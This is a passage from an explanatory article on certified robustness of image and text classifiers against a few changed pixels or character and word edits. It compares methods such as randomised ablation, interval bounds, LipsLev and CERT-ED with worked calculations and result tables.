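where each input can range from −1 to 1. At the original input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), its value is 3.95. The first input can lower it by at most 1.4, the second by 3 and the third by 11.55. If all three can change, the lowest value is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12. If only two can change, it is 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6. Carried through the rest of the network, this difference raises the lower limit on the final score from −1 to 0.05, which is enough to prove that the score stays above zero.

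These limits are still too loose to certify most images without a covering design. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen took the first 100 test images for each network and allowed any one pixel to change. Calzone gave the exact number of images whose classification no such change could flip.

| Images and network | Classified correctly | No one-pixel flip exists | Certified by the new limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
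| Digits, fully connected, adversarially trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

For 94 images, no one-pixel change could flip the large digit network's answer, yet the method certified none of them. Counting each failure to certify as a flip would have made a fairly robust network look completely fragile.

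The new limits work better on the smaller sets of pixels that CoVerD checks. They often succeed on larger sets than GPUPoly's usual limits do, so the covering design needs fewer sets. Adding them made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast at proving images safe on each network's hardest budget. It was sometimes slower with the new limits, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

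### Voting over mostly hidden images

Exact verification has to follow the calculations inside the network, so it works only on small networks. Randomised ablation avoids this limit by combining many of the network's answers. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the image, run the network on what remains, and repeat this many times with different pixels hidden. The system returns the most common answer. The network can be any size because the proof depends only on how often it gives each answer.

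For handwritten digits, they kept 45 of the 784 pixels and marked the others as missing. Suppose an attacker changes five pixels. If all five are hidden, the network receives exactly the same input as it would from the original image, so it gives the same answer. The chance that a random choice of 45 pixels misses all five is

739/784 × 738/783 × 737/782 × 736/781 × 735/780 ≈ 0.744.

The first fraction is the chance that the first altered pixel is among the 739 hidden ones, and each later fraction does the same for the next altered pixel. The attacker can therefore influence at most 25.6 per cent of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes were for the original answer and now go to a single rival. If the original answer had more than 75.6 per cent of the votes, it still has more than half, so the system's answer cannot change. For d pixels, of which the system keeps k and the attacker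 changes r, the general formula for the share of votes at risk is

1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

The vote shares in this argument are averages over all possible choices of 45 pixels, which are too many to try. Levine and Feizi estimated them from 10,000 random choices per image and calculated a lower limit with 95 per cent confidence. A five-pixel certificate requires this lower limit to exceed 75.6 per cent. If 7,600 of the 10,000 samples give the same answer, the limit is about 75.3 per cent, which is too low, whereas 7,700 would raise it to about 76.3 per cent and allow the certificate.

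At this confidence level, the probability that sampling produces a false certificate for any given image is at most 5 per cent. More samples can reduce this risk. Levine and Feizi repeated the calculation on two of the datasets with 100,000 samples and 99.9 per cent confidence, and the typical certificate stayed the same size. The system also estimates its answer from samples each time someone uses it, which adds a small risk of error, and it abstains if the vote is too close.

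The number of pixels kept determines the balance between accuracy and protection. The last column gives the median, counting misclassified digits as uncertified.

| Pixels kept out of 784 | Digits classified correctly | Median number of changed pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Five pixels are too few for the network to classify most digits. With 100, it is more accurate, but each altered pixel is more likely to be among those kept, which puts more of the votes at risk. With 45, a certificate can cover at most 11 changed pixels, even if the vote is unanimous, because 12 changes would put more than half the votes at risk.

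Accuracy fell more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of seven pixels but reduced accuracy from 93.0 to 78.3 per cent. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels covered 16 changed pixels and reduced accuracy from about 76 to 61 per cent. Each certificate also required running the network thousands of times.

Levine and Feizi then attacked the digit classifier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to cause a wrong answer or an abstention, while the median certificate was eight pixels. For a typical digit, the smallest change that works therefore lies between these figures. A later method may narrow the gap. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports that it gives better certificates than randomised ablation at most budgets on digits and small pictures of clothing.

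### Intervals for typing errors

Interval calculations can also cover changes to text, with some preparation. A classifier first turns each character into a list of numbers. If the interval for each position includes every character that could appear there, the intervals allow the whole sentence to change at once, and the proof almost always fails.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* solves this by calculating how far a single typing error can move each unit in the first layer. Suppose a unit has the value 1.0, and the possible single errors move it to values between 0.8 and 1.3. Up to three errors can lower it by at most 3 × 0.2 and raise it by at most 3 × 0.3, so its value stays between 0.4 and 1.9. The program calculates these limits for every first-layer unit and passes them through the later layers as intervals. It has to run every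 version with one error through the first layer, but the later layers need only two passes, however many errors are allowed.

These intervals are too wide to prove much about a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The paper therefore adds the worst case within the intervals to the training loss, which trains the network to keep its intervals narrow. The resulting classifier is included in the table of film-review sentences above. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 79.8 to 74.2 per cent, but exhaustive testing with up to three errors showed that 73.1 per cent of the sentences were still classified correctly.

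The rule covers only replacements. An inserted letter shifts all the later ones, so the effects of several edits no longer add up in the same way. The classifiers also had only a few layers, and according to the paper, the intervals will probably become looser in deeper networks.

### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

LipsLev, the 2025 method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here, one unit is an edit distance of 1. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then r edits can change it by at most r × G. The answer is therefore safe as long as

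r × G < margin.

Suppose the margin is 7 and G is 3. After two edits, the margin is still at least 1, so the certificate covers two edits. Three edits could bring the margin down to −2. If there are several rival answers, the program repeats this calculation for each and uses the smallest result.

To find G, the program calculates a limit for each part of the network and multiplies these limits. If one edit changes the numbers that represent the text by at most 1, the next layer at most doubles the change, and the output layer multiplies it by at most 1.5, then G is 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. This is a cautious figure because it assumes the worst possible effect at every stage.

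Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the method on AG-News, a collection of news reports sorted by topic. During training, they divided each layer's output by its limit to keep G at or below 1. The table gives the results for their most accurate classifier, which labelled 74.8 per cent of unaltered reports correctly.

| Method | Correct and not flipped, one edit | Correct and not flipped, two edits | Average time per report |
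|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with Charmer (upper limit) | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7 seconds |
| Exhaustive testing (exact) | 62.07% | too slow | 29 seconds |
| Interval bounds (lower limit) | 29.10% | not applicable | 32 seconds |
| LipsLev (lower limit) | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 seconds |

Exhaustive testing shows that, at one edit, LipsLev missed more than a third of the reports it could have certified. Exhaustive testing is therefore the better choice for one edit if a tester has half a minute per report. LipsLev is useful at two edits, where exhaustive testing took too long, or in a system that must issue certificates while in use. The true share of reports that could be certified at two edits could be anywhere from 13.93 to 46.47 per cent.

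The gap between the share of texts LipsLev certified and the share still correctly classified after the attack varied widely between collections. On 50 articles sampled from a fake-news collection, LipsLev certified 75.3 per cent at two edits, and the attack left 79.3 per cent correctly classified. On IMDB film reviews, LipsLev certified at most 6.8 per cent at two edits, while the attack on the same classifier left 52.2 per cent correctly classified.

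The training that makes these proofs possible reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on film-review sentences, the same design reached 87.2 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 66.6 per cent with the limits on each layer. Always giving the more common answer would score 55.7 per cent. All the classifiers in these tests had a single convolutional layer.

### Voting over shortened texts

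Text classifiers can also use random voting. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes most of the words in a text at random, classifies what remains, and returns the most common answer over many repetitions. It deletes words instead of replacing them with blanks so that the proof also covers insertions. If an attacker inserts a word and the system happens to delete it, the remaining text could also have come from the original, whereas a blank would still show that there had been an extra word.

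Suppose the system deletes each word with a probability of 90 per cent, and an attacker replaces r words. All the altered words disappear with probability 0.9ʳ, so the attacker can influence at most a share 1 − 0.9ʳ of the votes. The leading answer could lose that share and its closest rival could gain it. The answer is therefore safe if the gap between them is more than

2 × (1 − 0.9ʳ).

The required gap is 54.2 percentage points for three words and 68.8 for four. If the leading answer has 75 per cent of the votes and its rival has 20 per cent, the gap is 55 points, so the certificate covers three words. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. In practice, the system has to use cautious estimates of the vote shares. Huang and colleagues based theirs on 4,000 samples per text and a 95 per cent confidence level.

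They used RoBERTa, a transformer from the same family as BERT, and trained it further on texts with most of the words deleted.

| Texts | Average length in words | Words deleted | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median number of word edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
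| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Voting reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these tasks because many of a text's words usually indicate its topic or type. Accuracy fell most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on single words, such as "not", which the random deletion often removes.

Each of these edits changes a whole word, defined as the text between spaces. Adding a comma directly after a word counts as replacing that word, so the median certificate for a news report covers two added commas. Putting a space inside a word turns it into two words, which counts as two edits. LipsLev would count the same space as one edit, so a certificate for "two edits" means little unless the supplier specifies the unit.

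### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kinds of change it defines. A five-pixel certificate, for example, does not cover a shift of one grey level in every pixel. Huang and colleagues point out that a certificate for word replacements no longer applies once an attacker inserts a single word. A certificate also applies only to the exact system analysed in the proof. With random voting, the proof covers the whole voting system, so a developer who deploys only the network inside it loses the guarantee.

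The definition can also include changes that should alter the answer. A two-word certificate for the review "The film was not good" would guarantee the same label even if someone deleted "not". That would be an invariance error, like those of the certified digit classifier described earlier.

Large language models are harder to verify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge and say that neither LipsLev nor the interval method for symbol substitutions covers transformers, the design these models use. They list other methods that verify transformers against synonyms, but those do not handle insertions or deletions. Two obstacles are particularly relevant to punctuation edits. A proof would have to bound how much one edit can change the tokens, and standard transformers have no fixed Lipschitz constant, so there is no G to divide the margin by.

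Random voting avoids both obstacles because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In principle, a developer could apply it to a large language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. But the model would have to answer well with 80 to 95 per cent of the words removed, and each certificate in Huang and colleagues' tests took 5,000 runs, including 1,000 to choose the answer. At ten runs a second, each text would take more than eight minutes.

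Testing every possible insertion of one punctuation mark is quicker, and it leaves no statistical doubt if the model's answers are repeatable. A 20-token text has 630 such insertions, which take about a minute to test at the same speed.
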